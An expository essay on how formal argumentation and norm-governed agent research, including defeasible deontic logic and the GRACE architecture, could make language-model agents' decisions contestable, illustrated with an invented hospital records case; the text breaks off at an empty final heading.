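# Formal argumentation and norm-governed agents: what they offer for making AI agents' decisions contestable

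## What it means to contest an agent's decision, and the two fields that studied it

A decision is contestable if an affected person can challenge it on stated grounds and a successful challenge can change it. Some people will want to challenge the decisions of language-model agents, which are large language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. These agents now change bookings, edit shared records and send messages, often affecting people who never chose to deal with them. Two branches of artificial intelligence research, both decades older than these agents, offer ways to handle such challenges. Formal argumentation studies which conclusions can be accepted when arguments attack one another. Research on normative multi-agent systems studies software agents that follow norms, weigh them against each other and sometimes break them. A norm here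 is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, which the agent is able to break. Norms provide many of the grounds for a challenge, and formal argumentation can be used to work out whether the challenge succeeds.

### A night call for a patient's records

Take an invented case. A hospital runs a language-model agent that answers requests for patient records. One night a doctor phones and asks about a patient who is unconscious and so cannot consent to anything. Three norms apply to the agent:

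- N1 forbids disclosing a patient's records without the patient's consent.
- N2 requires giving treating clinicians what they need in an emergency.
- N3 requires telling the patient within a day of any disclosure without consent.

The agent releases the allergy list and nothing else. The patient later objects.

If the doctor really needed the list, the agent could not have satisfied both N1 and N2, and N3 applies only because the agent departed from N1. The patient could therefore make several different complaints, and answering one would not answer the others. The patient could argue that the caller was not a treating clinician or that there was no emergency. The patient could also accept the agent's view of the facts but hold that consent should have come first anyway, or accept the disclosure but complain that nobody mentioned it within the day.

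### Contesting a decision and having it explained

Contesting a decision is different from explaining it, though people easily confuse the two because anyone who wants to contest a decision usually needs an explanation first. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on the regulation of public-sector AI, defines explainability as providing information about a system's logic, core parameters and purposes, and contestability as the ways in which operators, decision subjects and third parties can challenge an algorithmic decision. The hospital could give the patient a full and honest account of why the agent released the list, yet provide no way to object. The account might also explain the release without justifying it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) makes this distinction, while calling explanation an enabler of contesting. For example, "The caller gave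 a clinician's name and ward" explains the release, but the dispute is about whether a name and a ward were enough.

Philosophers have proposed a narrower definition. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They use "revoked" to also cover reviewing the decision, correcting it or rerunning the procedure. They distinguish contestability from justification, which concerns whether an institution may use a model at all, and from recourse, which concerns the next decision. An example of recourse is telling a rejected job applicant that one more internship would have led to an interview, which presumes that the rejection was sound and that the applicant should adapt. A hospital offering recourse might advise the patient to register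 a consent preference for future emergencies, but this would do nothing about the disclosure that already happened.

Huang and Grote also describe the relation between the two sides as adversarial, since an institution may have reason to hide its errors. They distinguish the evidence that should trigger a review from the evidence that should overturn a decision. Their own definition uses the lower standard, a serious possibility of error.

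Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, formalize that presumption of error. Let y be the fact the decision maker cares about, such as whether a loan applicant will repay (y = 1 if so). A decision is normatively correct if it equals y. Nobody can observe y in advance, so the lender accepts some risk and approves an applicant with features x when the probability of repayment, p(x), exceeds a threshold τ. A decision that follows this rule is epistemically correct. But the lender can only estimate p from the features on file, and both the estimate and the file can be wrong. Contesting the decision means producing evidence that it differs from the normatively or the epistemically correct one. By its own standards, a decision maker should respond to three kinds of evidence: equally well-supported models that disagree about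 this person, a wrong entry in the file, and a neglected fact that would reverse the result. Standard explanations of machine-learning models give weaker grounds for overturning a decision because, even when combined with sensible human intuitions, they reveal only that there is an error somewhere among similar cases.

This analysis deliberately leaves out challenges to the decision maker's norms. But the patient may be challenging those norms, by accepting every fact and denying that N2 outweighs N1. Settling that dispute requires a statement of the norms and a method for weighing arguments about them, and the two older fields have a great deal to offer on both.

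### What contesting needs

Contesting an agent's decision requires stated reasons, a way to object, someone to judge the objection, and a decision that can change. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list for automated decisions in general: explanations, grounds for contestation, interaction and redress.

How much an agent's stated reasons must contain depends on what a person wants to contest. Leofante and colleagues distinguish objecting to an output, to how the system reached it, and to the model as a whole. In their example, a bank's model grants loans only to people who are continuously employed, meaning that they have a job and have taken no career breaks. An applicant who took parental leave can object to the refusal without hearing any reason. If the bank reveals that career breaks counted against the application,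 the applicant can object to that too. Only someone who sees the model's rules can object to the step that treats parental leave as a gap in employment. Likewise, in the hospital example, a patient who saw only a score showing that the caller's role had a large influence on the agent would not know whether the agent considered N1 at all.

People outside the transaction must also be able to object. The patient never used the agent and was unconscious when it acted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests that an affected third party may need fairly little: the action that involved them, the authority the agent claimed for it, the organisation responsible, and a route to correction. They can't use that route if they don't know about the action, so N3 matters to the contest and may also be its subject.

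Leofante and colleagues have the contested system itself assess the grounds for a challenge. That may be enough for a first reply, but a patient who distrusts the agent has little reason to accept its judgment of its own conduct. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for impartial reconsideration on a defined timeline. For a private company, this could mean an appeal unit structurally separate from the people who run the system, with an outside ombud, tribunal or regulator above it. The reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, and the provider must not choose which cases they hear. Shi and DiFranzo reach the same conclusion from accountability theory, which requires a forum that can question an actor, judge it and demand correction. A log can serve as evidence in that forum but cannot replace it.

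Contesting a decision also requires that something about it can change. The doctor has already heard the list, and no ruling will undo that, but the hospital can still change its finding that the disclosure was justified, the notice it owes the patient, and the way the agent treats the next call of this kind. In the loan example, Leofante and colleagues describe redress as adding an exception for parental leave to the rule on career breaks. Redress for an agent's action will often mean revising a rule in this way, because actions in the world are harder to reverse than classifications.

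Public descriptions of current agents focus on how actions are recorded and cover little of what happens afterwards. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public artifacts about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mainly documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, independent validation of the agent's work in 4, recovery in 2, and contestability in 1. The sample favoured technically detailed artifacts. The counts also reflect only what developers and researchers make public, so undisclosed appeal procedures may exist, though affected people could hardly use them.

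### Formal argumentation, from Toulmin to graded arguments

Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, a chapter of the field's handbook, traces much of the informal background to Stephen Toulmin's 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*. Toulmin complained that logicians neglected ordinary reasoning. In his scheme, a "warrant" leads from data to a claim, and a "rebuttal" is an exception to the warrant. In the hospital example, the data are that a treating clinician asks in an emergency, the claim is that the agent should release the list, N2 is the warrant, and "unless the caller is an impostor" is a rebuttal. Toulmin also held that outside mathematics an argument's validity depends on whether someone can defend it in a properly conducted dispute, which is close to the idea of a contestable decision.

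Computer scientists approached the problem differently, through nonmonotonic logics, which they began to build around 1980. In these logics, a new fact can remove a conclusion that older facts supported. In the stock example, we presume that a bird called Tweety flies until we learn that it is a penguin. Such reasoning relies on defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold by default unless an exception or a stronger reason defeats them. The philosopher John Pollock worked out an argument-based theory of this reasoning in 1979 but kept it to himself until 1987. Prakken reports that Pollock later explained, "being ignorant of AI, I did not think anyone would be interested."

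In 1995 Phan Minh Dung showed that one can work out which arguments to accept from only a set of arguments and a record of which attack which. Prakken credits Dung's paper with making argumentation respectable in mainstream AI. Because Dung's framework is abstract, it gives no guidance on how to build arguments so that the results are sensible. Structured argumentation provides that guidance by specifying premises, rules and the points at which one argument can attack another. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, describe how one such framework, ASPIC, brought together work partly older than Dung's paper, and how its successor, ASPIC+, covered a wider range of systems, including those that use common patterns of argument. Other researchers wanted to assign degrees rather than simply accept or reject. Pollock had already computed degrees of justification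 for beliefs, in a system that spelled out the inferences inside each argument. *Graduality in Argumentation* (2005) added graded values to Dung's framework, which does not represent those inferences.

Prakken divides all this work into inference and dialogue. Inference concerns which conclusions follow from a fixed body of information, while dialogue concerns what moves the parties to a dispute may make as the information changes. He calls the theory of inference mature but finds only scattered systems for dialogue. This is a slight problem for contesting decisions, because a challenge is a dialogue in which the patient may bring facts that the agent never had.

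### Norms and agents, from von Wright to the handbooks

The formal study of norms dates largely from 1951, when the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, which he called deontic logic. It deals with relations among statements about these, such as whether one obligation entails another, and was not originally developed with software in mind. By 2004 the regular workshops on deontic logic in computer science (DEON) had begun to cover systems of many interacting agents.

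Agent researchers were meanwhile building electronic institutions, software environments in which roles, protocols and rules structure what participants may do. In 2005 a symposium called NorMAS, at the convention of the British society AISB, brought these interests together. Its topics ranged from implementing norms in electronic institutions to emotions and social control. Schloss Dagstuhl, the German centre for computer science meetings, held a seminar in 2007 on the premise that artificial agents need norms to collaborate with people. According to one contribution to that seminar, an agent can use a norm both to choose what to do and to justify a course of action afterwards. A patient's objection calls for a justification. The third Dagstuhl seminar, in 2012, produced the book *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, which uses that term for any system where norms affect individual and collective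 behaviour. A further seminar in 2015 prepared a handbook.

The two fields shared researchers as well as subject matter. Francesca Toni presented work on normative agents at the 2005 symposium and co-authored the 2024 paper by Leofante and colleagues.

### How developers align language models, and why the reasons are hard to challenge

Developers of language models have mostly used other methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and training pushes the first model towards answers with a high reward. Developers also write down how a model should behave. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own drafts against written principles, and the developer then trains it on the revisions. Once an agent is in use, operators add permissions, logs and monitors.

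These methods shape behaviour well enough for many purposes, but they give an objector little to challenge. A reward combines privacy, helpfulness and caution into a single number, which does not record that N2 outweighed N1. A written principle is easier to dispute, but an objector cannot tell from its text how training turned it into a disposition, or whether the model applied it on the night in question. The agent can produce reasons on request, but Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may then also be the one that explains and validates its act.

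There is also no obvious place to record the correction when an objection succeeds. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with older knowledge-based systems, which had a "tell" operation that let an engineer add or correct a fact. The system would then reason from the corrected version from then on. With a language model, a correction in the prompt lasts only for the session, and changing the model itself means retraining at least part of it, which costs money and has consequences beyond the point at issue. The contrast is weaker for agents with external memory or editable instructions, but even there a corrected sentence influences the next decision without determining it.

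### Why the older work stayed on the shelf

The main obstacle was that an argumentation or norm system reasons only from what someone has written into it. The hospital's system would need rules for what counts as an emergency, who counts as a treating clinician, and what a clinician needs from each kind of record. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) says that this dependence on hand-crafted knowledge bases and domain-specific rules often limited the practical use of argumentation. Bădică and colleagues describe the same problem in rule-based systems generally, where engineers could trace every step but the system failed on questions outside its rules. On contestability in particular, Freiesleben and colleagues consider Algocate, a 2021 tool that lets people contest decisions by reference to norms, sound in conception but difficult to implement,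 because it requires a complete logical specification of the norms and an ordering of argument strengths.

The evidence was also thin. Prakken sorts applications into theoretical ones, which show on a worked example that a model is adequate, user-oriented ones, and fielded ones, which the intended users have tried in a realistic setting. In law, perhaps the most natural field for argumentation, nearly all the applications he lists are theoretical. He knew of one fielded system there, CATO, which researchers tested for teaching American law students to argue from cases. The evidence was better in medicine, where John Fox and colleagues had systems in use and doctors tried out a system for deliberating about donor organs. A worked example chosen by a formalism's designers mainly shows that the formalism can express that example. It is poor evidence of how the formalism will handle requests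 that nobody foresaw, and a records agent will get plenty of those.

Holding separate meetings also did some harm. Argumentation researchers have their own conference, COMMA, and several workshops. The norms community had DEON and NorMAS, and agent research as a whole has the AAMAS conference, with its own foundation and journal. Similar separation had slowed the field before. Toulmin's ideas had little connection with computational work until about 2000, when a meeting at Bonskeid in Scotland brought formal and informal researchers together. Still, I would not put too much weight on the conferences, because Prakken notes that argumentation was a topic at all the main AI conferences and in the major journals. Machine-learning researchers could have found it there, but they had less reason to look while every application began with months of writing rules.

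Language models change that, because they can read a policy or a phone transcript and propose the arguments in it. Vasileiou and colleagues expect this ability to lift the old limit, but they concede that existing prototypes operate in constrained settings.

### Two invitations to use it

In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025), themselves members of the agents community, argue that builders of language-model agents are meeting problems that the community has studied for decades. They partly blame the community itself, which they write "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work."

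Their paper sets out ten concepts from agent research in a table and judges how far current systems have each. Six get a cross:

- explicit beliefs, desires and intentions
- incentive design
- negotiation and argumentation
- norms, institutions and roles
- trust and reputation
- voting and other forms of social choice

Communication protocols, joint planning, game theory and the modelling of other agents' beliefs get slightly better ratings in the table, as ad hoc, shallow, minimal or rudimentary. These ratings are the judgment of two researchers with a tradition to defend, who report no survey of systems to support it. The entries on capability, such as shallow coordination, will also go out of date faster than those on explicit structure. An agent may coordinate very well and still keep no statement of its norms that an outsider could inspect.

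Dignum and Dignum argue that agents should be able to break norms. The easy way to implement a norm is to make it a constraint on what the agent can do, which the field calls regimentation. But they think a norm's importance becomes clear when someone decides to violate it. Their example is a man who speeds to get his partner to hospital before she gives birth. Everyone accepts the violation, and the speed limit remains in force. If the hospital had regimented N1, its agent could not have released the allergy list to anyone without consent, even in an emergency. Dignum and Dignum would start from a traditional agent with explicit goals and norms and let a language model fill in specific parts, with the agent checking the results.

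A year earlier, in alignment research, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticised the assumption that aligning an AI system means satisfying human preferences. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, describes how an agent should pursue its preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable. The paper argued that AI systems should be held to normative standards that suit their social roles, on terms agreed by the people concerned. A records agent would then be held to the standards for handling records, whatever the caller preferred.

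Reasoning about such standards needs a theory, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point alignment researchers to existing ones. They name Dung's argumentation frameworks, for computing acceptable sets of arguments, and von Wright's deontic logic, for reasoning about which norms an agent must comply with and which follow from others. They argued for a formal theory partly because language models of the time reasoned unreliably about norms, a reason that has weakened as models have improved. They also argue that without a formal theory, people can check a chain of normative reasoning only against human judgments, which are often fallible. This argument does not depend on how well models reason. They grant that people must ultimately judge the theory too, but a theory is more systematic and precise than case-by-case judgment.

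They think the remaining work is mostly integration, and they sketch three routes. Normative reasoning programs could generate consistent sets of arguments to train language models on. They could also scaffold and check a model's output. Or the model could do little more than translate between ordinary language and a formal system that does the reasoning. The routes differ a good deal in what they would give the patient. Training on well-formed arguments may improve the agent's judgment, but it leaves the reasons inside the model. With the third route, the reasons that settle the case are in a form that a person can read and attack, provided the translation is right and someone has first written N1, N2 and N3 precisely enough to reason with.

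## Writing an agent's norms as rules with exceptions

Before anyone can argue about whether N2 outweighed N1, the hospital has to write both norms in a form the agent can reason with. It also has to choose which requirements to write as norms and which to regiment, meaning to make impossible for the agent to break.

### Blocking an action or forbidding it

Regimentation suits a requirement that software can test exactly and that nobody would ever want broken. For instance, the hospital could remove the agent's ability to delete records, so that no caller could persuade it to delete one. But a block also applies in cases its designers did not foresee. It also leaves less to contest, because the agent doesn't weigh any reasons in the case at hand, and someone harmed by the block can only challenge the decision to install it.

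Some requirements also cannot be tested exactly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers guards, which are software that filters a language model's output. It proves that, for a model that could write any text of finite length, a guard can stop all forbidden outputs and no permitted ones only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can tell for every text whether it breaks the policy. If the policy is undecidable, a guard that stops every forbidden output must also stop infinitely many permitted ones. Some policies are decidable, which leaves room for regimentation. N1 is difficult for a simpler reason. Whether releasing an allergy list is wrong depends on the patient's condition and the caller's identity, and a filter that reads only the outgoing message cannot determine either.

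If the hospital writes N1 as a norm instead, the agent can also break it for a bad reason, so the hospital has to watch for violations. A sensible hospital would probably use both approaches. It could make it impossible for the agent to send a whole record to an outside address, and use N1 and N2 to govern smaller disclosures.

### Why plain deontic logic is not enough

Deontic logic is the obvious language for norms. In its standard form, which grew out of von Wright's 1951 system, Op means that p is obligatory, O¬p means that p is forbidden, and ¬O¬p means that p is permitted, where ¬ means "not". On the usual interpretation, Op is true if p holds in every ideal world, that is, every world in which everyone meets every obligation. It follows that O(p → q) and Op together imply Oq, and that Op and O¬p cannot both be true if there is at least one ideal world.

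This produces some odd results. A duty to mail a letter entails a duty to mail it or burn it, because any world in which you mail it is a world in which you mail it or burn it. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark, includes this inference and marks it invalid, so a model that correctly applied standard deontic logic would get the item wrong.

Exceptions cause more trouble. Suppose the hospital writes N1 as "if there is no consent, O¬disclose" and N2 as "if a treating clinician needs the list in an emergency, O disclose". On the night of the call both conditions hold, so both obligations follow. The logic doesn't allow conflicting obligations, so the result is a contradiction, from which anything can be derived in classical logic. If the hospital writes the exception into N1, so that N1 applies only when there is no consent and no emergency, it has to rewrite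 N1 for every further exception, such as a court order. The agent also has to establish that none of the exceptions holds before it can refuse anybody.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about contrary-to-duty norms, which say what to do once someone has broken another norm. It has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
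3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The four seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. With g for going and t for telling, the natural translation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t, and ¬g. The first two formulas imply Ot and the last two imply O¬t, which is a contradiction.

Moving the O does not help, because it removes the contradiction only by making one of the sentences follow from another. If the second sentence becomes g → Ot, it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, since a conditional with a false condition counts as true. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first. Jones goes in every ideal world, so the conditional is true there whatever he tells anyone.

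N3 is a contrary-to-duty norm, and it raises the same problem. Suppose, setting N2 aside, that the agent breaks N1 on a night with no emergency. Any hospital would also want an accuracy rule that the agent must not send the patient a notice of disclosure if it disclosed nothing. If d stands for disclosing the list and n for sending the notice, then N1 is O¬d, the accuracy rule is O(¬d → ¬n), N3 is d → On, and d is a fact. N1 and the accuracy rule together imply O¬n, while N3 and d imply On, so the agent must both notify the patient and not do so.

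If the hospital rewrites N3 as O(d → n), it removes the contradiction but also the patient's right to hear about the disclosure. The rewritten N3 already follows from N1, as does O(d → ¬n), and neither creates a duty to notify once the disclosure has happened. This is because the ideal worlds contain no disclosure, so they can't be used to work out what to do after one.

### Rules that hold by default

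Defeasible deontic logic handles both exceptions and contrary-to-duty norms by letting a rule lose to another rule without becoming false. It has four main parts:

- A strict rule (→) has a conclusion that holds whenever its premises do. An allergy list is always part of a patient's record.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) has a conclusion that holds only by default.
- A defeater (⤳) can block a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite one.
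- A priority relation (>) says which of two conflicting rules prevails.

*A Deontic Argumentation Framework Based on Deontic Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret, 2018) uses a version of the logic that leaves out strict rules and separates constitutive rules, which classify facts, from rules that create obligations or permissions.

A proof in this logic resembles a short argument. As Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, you first need an applicable rule for the conclusion, meaning one whose premises hold. Then you have to discard each rule for the opposite conclusion by showing that its premises fail, or defeat it with an applicable rule that has priority over it.

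Here are the hospital's norms in this form, with one rule about identifying callers and one defeater:

- C1: caller gives a clinician's name and ward ⇒ caller is a treating clinician
- D1: call-back to the ward fails ⤳ caller is not a treating clinician
- N1: no consent ⇒ O¬disclose
- N2: caller is a treating clinician, emergency, list needed ⇒ O disclose
- N3: list disclosed, no consent ⇒ O notify within a day
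- N2 > N1

When the phone rings, the agent knows only that there is no consent. N1 applies and no other rule opposes it, so the agent must not disclose. Then the doctor gives a name and ward and describes the emergency. Under C1, the caller counts as a treating clinician, so N2 applies. N1 still conflicts with N2, but N2 has priority, so the agent can prove a duty to disclose. It withdraws its earlier conclusion without changing N1 itself.

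Suppose the agent calls the ward back and nobody there knows the doctor. D1 then blocks the conclusion that the caller is a treating clinician. Without that premise, the agent can discard N2, and the duty not to disclose returns. If the hospital had instead written D1 to block N2's conclusion, the failed call-back would have blocked the duty to disclose without restoring the duty not to disclose, because N2's premises would still hold and N2 would still outrank N1. The agent would then have had no duty either way, even though the caller might be an impostor.

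Writing N3 as its own rule, triggered by the fact of disclosure, keeps the patient's right to notice even when N2 overrides N1. The hospital could instead fold N3 into N1 with Governatori and colleagues' operator ⊗, which joins a norm to its fallback, as in "no consent ⇒ O¬disclose ⊗ notify". In their version, the fallback requires an argument that the agent did not do what the first part prescribes. A stricter reading also requires that the first obligation was in force. Under that reading, N2's priority over N1 would leave no broken obligation to make up for, and the patient would lose the notice in the kind of emergency the hospital had in mind.

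The list also lets the patient challenge a specific line. A patient who doubts the caller's identity can challenge C1, and one who thinks consent comes first can challenge N2 > N1. Governatori and colleagues note that a mechanical transformation can remove the priority relation without changing the conclusions. That may be convenient for a programmer, but the patient would no longer see the only line that ranks emergencies above consent.

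### Input/output logic and prioritised reasons

Another approach, input/output logic, treats each norm as a pair of a condition and an obligation. Facts go in and obligations come out. *Defeasible Normative Reasoning* (Arieli, van Berkel and Straßer) uses a version that adds constraints the obligations must respect. If applying all the norms would break a constraint, the reasoner finds the largest sets of norms that can be applied together. A cautious reasoner uses only the norms that belong to every such set.

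Arieli and colleagues give the example of Wilma, who has registered for two conferences and so has a reason to attend each. The conferences are on the same day and far apart. Wilma has also promised a supervisor to attend at least one, and university policy says that whoever attends a conference should apply for funding. The method sets aside the two norms about attending a particular conference, since each belongs to only some of the largest workable sets. It keeps the promise and the funding policy, so Wilma ought to attend one of the conferences and apply for funding, though no norm determines which conference to choose. They prove that these cautious conclusions match the grounded extension, the most cautious set of accepted arguments in Dung's framework.

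The method handles N3 well. Once the list is out, the hospital can enter the disclosure as both a fact and a constraint. N1's prohibition on disclosure is incompatible with that constraint, so it no longer guides what to do next, and N3 still produces the duty to notify. However, the cautious version has no priorities between norms, so it would set aside both N1 and N2 when applied to the original call.

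In the philosopher John Horty's account, a default links a fact to an action that the fact favours, which makes the fact a reason for the action. A theory consists of ordinary facts, a set of defaults and a priority ordering on the defaults. The emergency is a reason to disclose, the missing consent is a reason not to, and the ordering determines which is stronger. In practice this is close to defeasible deontic logic, and the two would usually give the same result for N1 and N2. But when nobody has ranked the rules, defeasible deontic logic proves neither obligation, while a system built on Horty's reasons can treat following either one as permissible.

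### GRACE, an architecture for language-model agents

GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, puts Horty's account around an AI agent. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object to designs in which a single policy both pursues the agent's goal and respects its norms. People affected by such an agent have no separate set of norms to challenge or revise. GRACE therefore splits the decision among three modules:

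1. The moral module reads the situation, applies the written reasons and produces a set of permitted action types, such as "protect this information" or "report a risk of harm".
2. The decision-making module, which may be a language model, proposes a concrete action that pursues the agent's goal within those types.
3. The guard checks the proposed action against the permitted types, and blocks it if it does not fit.

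A moral advisor outside the system, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, can correct the agent. The advisor names the action the agent took, the type of action it should have taken, and the reason.

The worked example is an imaginary AI therapist that starts with two defaults: protect sensitive information and, ranked higher, follow a patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and intend to hurt themselves. The moral module classifies the patient's location as sensitive, and the message contains no explicit wish, so the only permitted type of action is protecting the location. The decision-making module cannot usefully alert anyone under that restriction, so it does nothing. The guard detects no disclosure and allows this.

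The advisor then objects that the agent should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module had not permitted reporting, so it treats its own theory as the source of the error. It adds a third default, that foreseeable harm is a reason to report, and ranks it above the default on sensitive information, the only one triggered in the criticised case.

In a second message the patient announces the same plan and asks the agent not to intervene. All three defaults now apply. Reporting outranks protecting the location, but the correction did not establish whether it also outranks following the patient's wishes. The moral module permits both. If the decision-making module proposes a phone call to report the risk, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

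In the example, a correction becomes a readable rule, which is an advantage over retraining. But because a pair of reasons is left unranked, the decision-making module makes the most important choice in the second message, and its reasons may be hidden inside a neural network. A family that later asked why nobody called for help would learn from the moral module only that both options were allowed.

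The guard brings back regimentation, but only after the norms have been weighed. It must be able to determine whether an action belongs to a permitted type. Jahn and colleagues define action types as decidable, so in theory the guard can check this exactly. However, someone still has to write a decidable test for a type such as "reports the risk", and Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings the guard's check will be probabilistic at best.

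Nobody has yet shown how well GRACE works, and the therapy case is an illustration by the system's designers. Jahn and colleagues have two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are building a full version. They plan to measure how much the guidance reduces performance, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and whether the system can learn from real human overseers.

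### Getting the rules from a language model

Writing these rules has always been slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day. They tested whether language models could write the rules, using complaint-handling provisions from Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. They compared the models' rules with 52 rules written by experts, and counted a full match when both the conditions and the conclusion agreed in meaning.

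GPT-4o, given all the text at once, wrote 36 rules, of which 29 matched the experts' rules, a precision of 80.56%. Nearly half of the experts' 52 rules had no match. A fine-tuned GPT-4o had the best coverage, matching 36 of the 52 (69.23%) with a precision of 80%. In this comparison the models always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly.

Not every mismatch was a mistake, since the models sometimes split one expert rule into several or formalised part of a provision that the experts had left out. People also disagree about how to encode rules. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules agreed, even when judged by meaning. After the coders settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. So the models'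 scores measure agreement with one reading of the code, and a hospital that hired two careful coders would probably get two different versions of N2.

Some of the models' faults would matter under any reading. The models gave different names to the same condition, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days", which a logical reasoner treats as unrelated. One rule allowed a supplier to close a complaint after complying with certain other clauses, but no other rule established that the supplier had complied, so the permission had no effect. Likewise, if N2 mentions an "emergency" and the hospital's phone system records an "urgent request", N2 will never apply.

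The study also left out priorities, because they rarely came up in these provisions. A hospital could not do the same, as an example in the researchers' prompt shows. The example clause forbids disclosing personal information about a complaint, except with the consumer's consent or as required to manage a complaint with the industry ombudsman. The translation has one rule for the ban, one obliging disclosure when the ombudsman requests it, and one permitting disclosure with consent. With no priority among them, the consent rule cannot override the ban. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) found a similar gap when models translated traffic rules into the logic programming language Prolog. The models captured many "unless" exceptions but did not consistently encode which of two conflicting norms took priority. They also tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a plain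 prohibition with no time condition, so they may also lose N3's one-day deadline.

### Recognising which norm applies

An agent that has the right rules must still pick the relevant one. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) separates this task from discovering which norms a society has. It proposes asking a language model directly which norm applies to a described situation, but reports no tests.

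*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) has 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Models either answered directly or wrote a Prolog program that worked out the answer. On the hardest tax calculations, OpenAI's o3 scored best, at 44.4%. On the hardest housing questions, which have yes-or-no answers, the best macro-F1 score, an average of performance on the two answers, was about 47 out of 100, roughly what guessing would score if the answers were evenly split.

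The researchers selected these subsets to be difficult. The tax subset has only 35 cases, so the 95% interval around its top score runs from about 29% to 60%. The errors are more informative. Among the housing questions that three leading models failed on every attempt, the model had applied the wrong rule in 93.5% to 96.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. In the tax cases, models often found the right rule but entered the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status.

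Letting the model search the rules helps if the model is good enough. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the statute in a file that models could search with ordinary command-line tools, instead of pasting it into the prompt. GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% on the hard tax calculations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%, but the smaller open model Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. These scores are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now, because newer models have overtaken all three and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning in the GPT models. The results suggest that a hospital should test the model it plans to use, since the same search tools can raise or lower accuracy depending on the model.

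### Errors that run without complaint

A faulty translation into code often still runs. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model translated four test statements into code, and three of the translations passed as correct but were wrong. One was meant to check the distance between a satellite and the International Space Station, but it measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude. Four statements are too few to estimate an error rate, but a busy reviewer could easily miss this kind of mistake.

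Once such a rule is in place, a logic engine will apply it consistently to everyone. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that when language models draft rules and an engine executes them, the engine guarantees correct execution even if the rules are wrong. The paper still prefers this to having a model evaluate the rules directly, because models did well on shallow rules but poorly on exceptions nested three levels deep. A hospital's rules could easily get that deep: disclosure requires consent except in an emergency, but the emergency exception doesn't cover a caller who fails the call-back, unless the ward's phone line is down.

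Formal reasoning also exposes assumptions that a language model would fill in without stating them. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared language models with a logic solver on legal texts. The models often judged that a conclusion followed when the solver found that it did not, because the models had filled in a step missing from the premises. The models were more accurate overall, so the steps they added were often sensible. In the hospital, though, the missing step might be the assumption that anyone who knows the name of a ward works there. If the solver can't reach the conclusion without that step, someone has to write it down as C1, where the patient can dispute it.

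Exceptions are especially easy to get wrong. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that people often have to write norms by hand, and that finding the reasons that suspend a norm or bring it back into force may be even harder. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), on translating European privacy law, says that earlier systems rarely checked for exceptions that were too wide, or for procedural requirements that had turned into conditions on a substantive right. If a model translated N3 so that the agent could disclose only after notifying the patient, the change in wording would look minor, but the agent could never send an allergy list to an unconscious patient's doctor.

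The usual remedy is to test the rules before using them. In *Confidently Wrong*, subject experts write ordinary, unusual and borderline cases, and the rules must get every case right before deployment. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes translating rules into logic and back, checking whether the meaning has changed, and repairing the stage that went wrong. It tests this method on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas. The experts' test cases are still needed because a round trip can catch an exception lost in translation but not one that the original policy never mentioned.

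### What counts as an emergency

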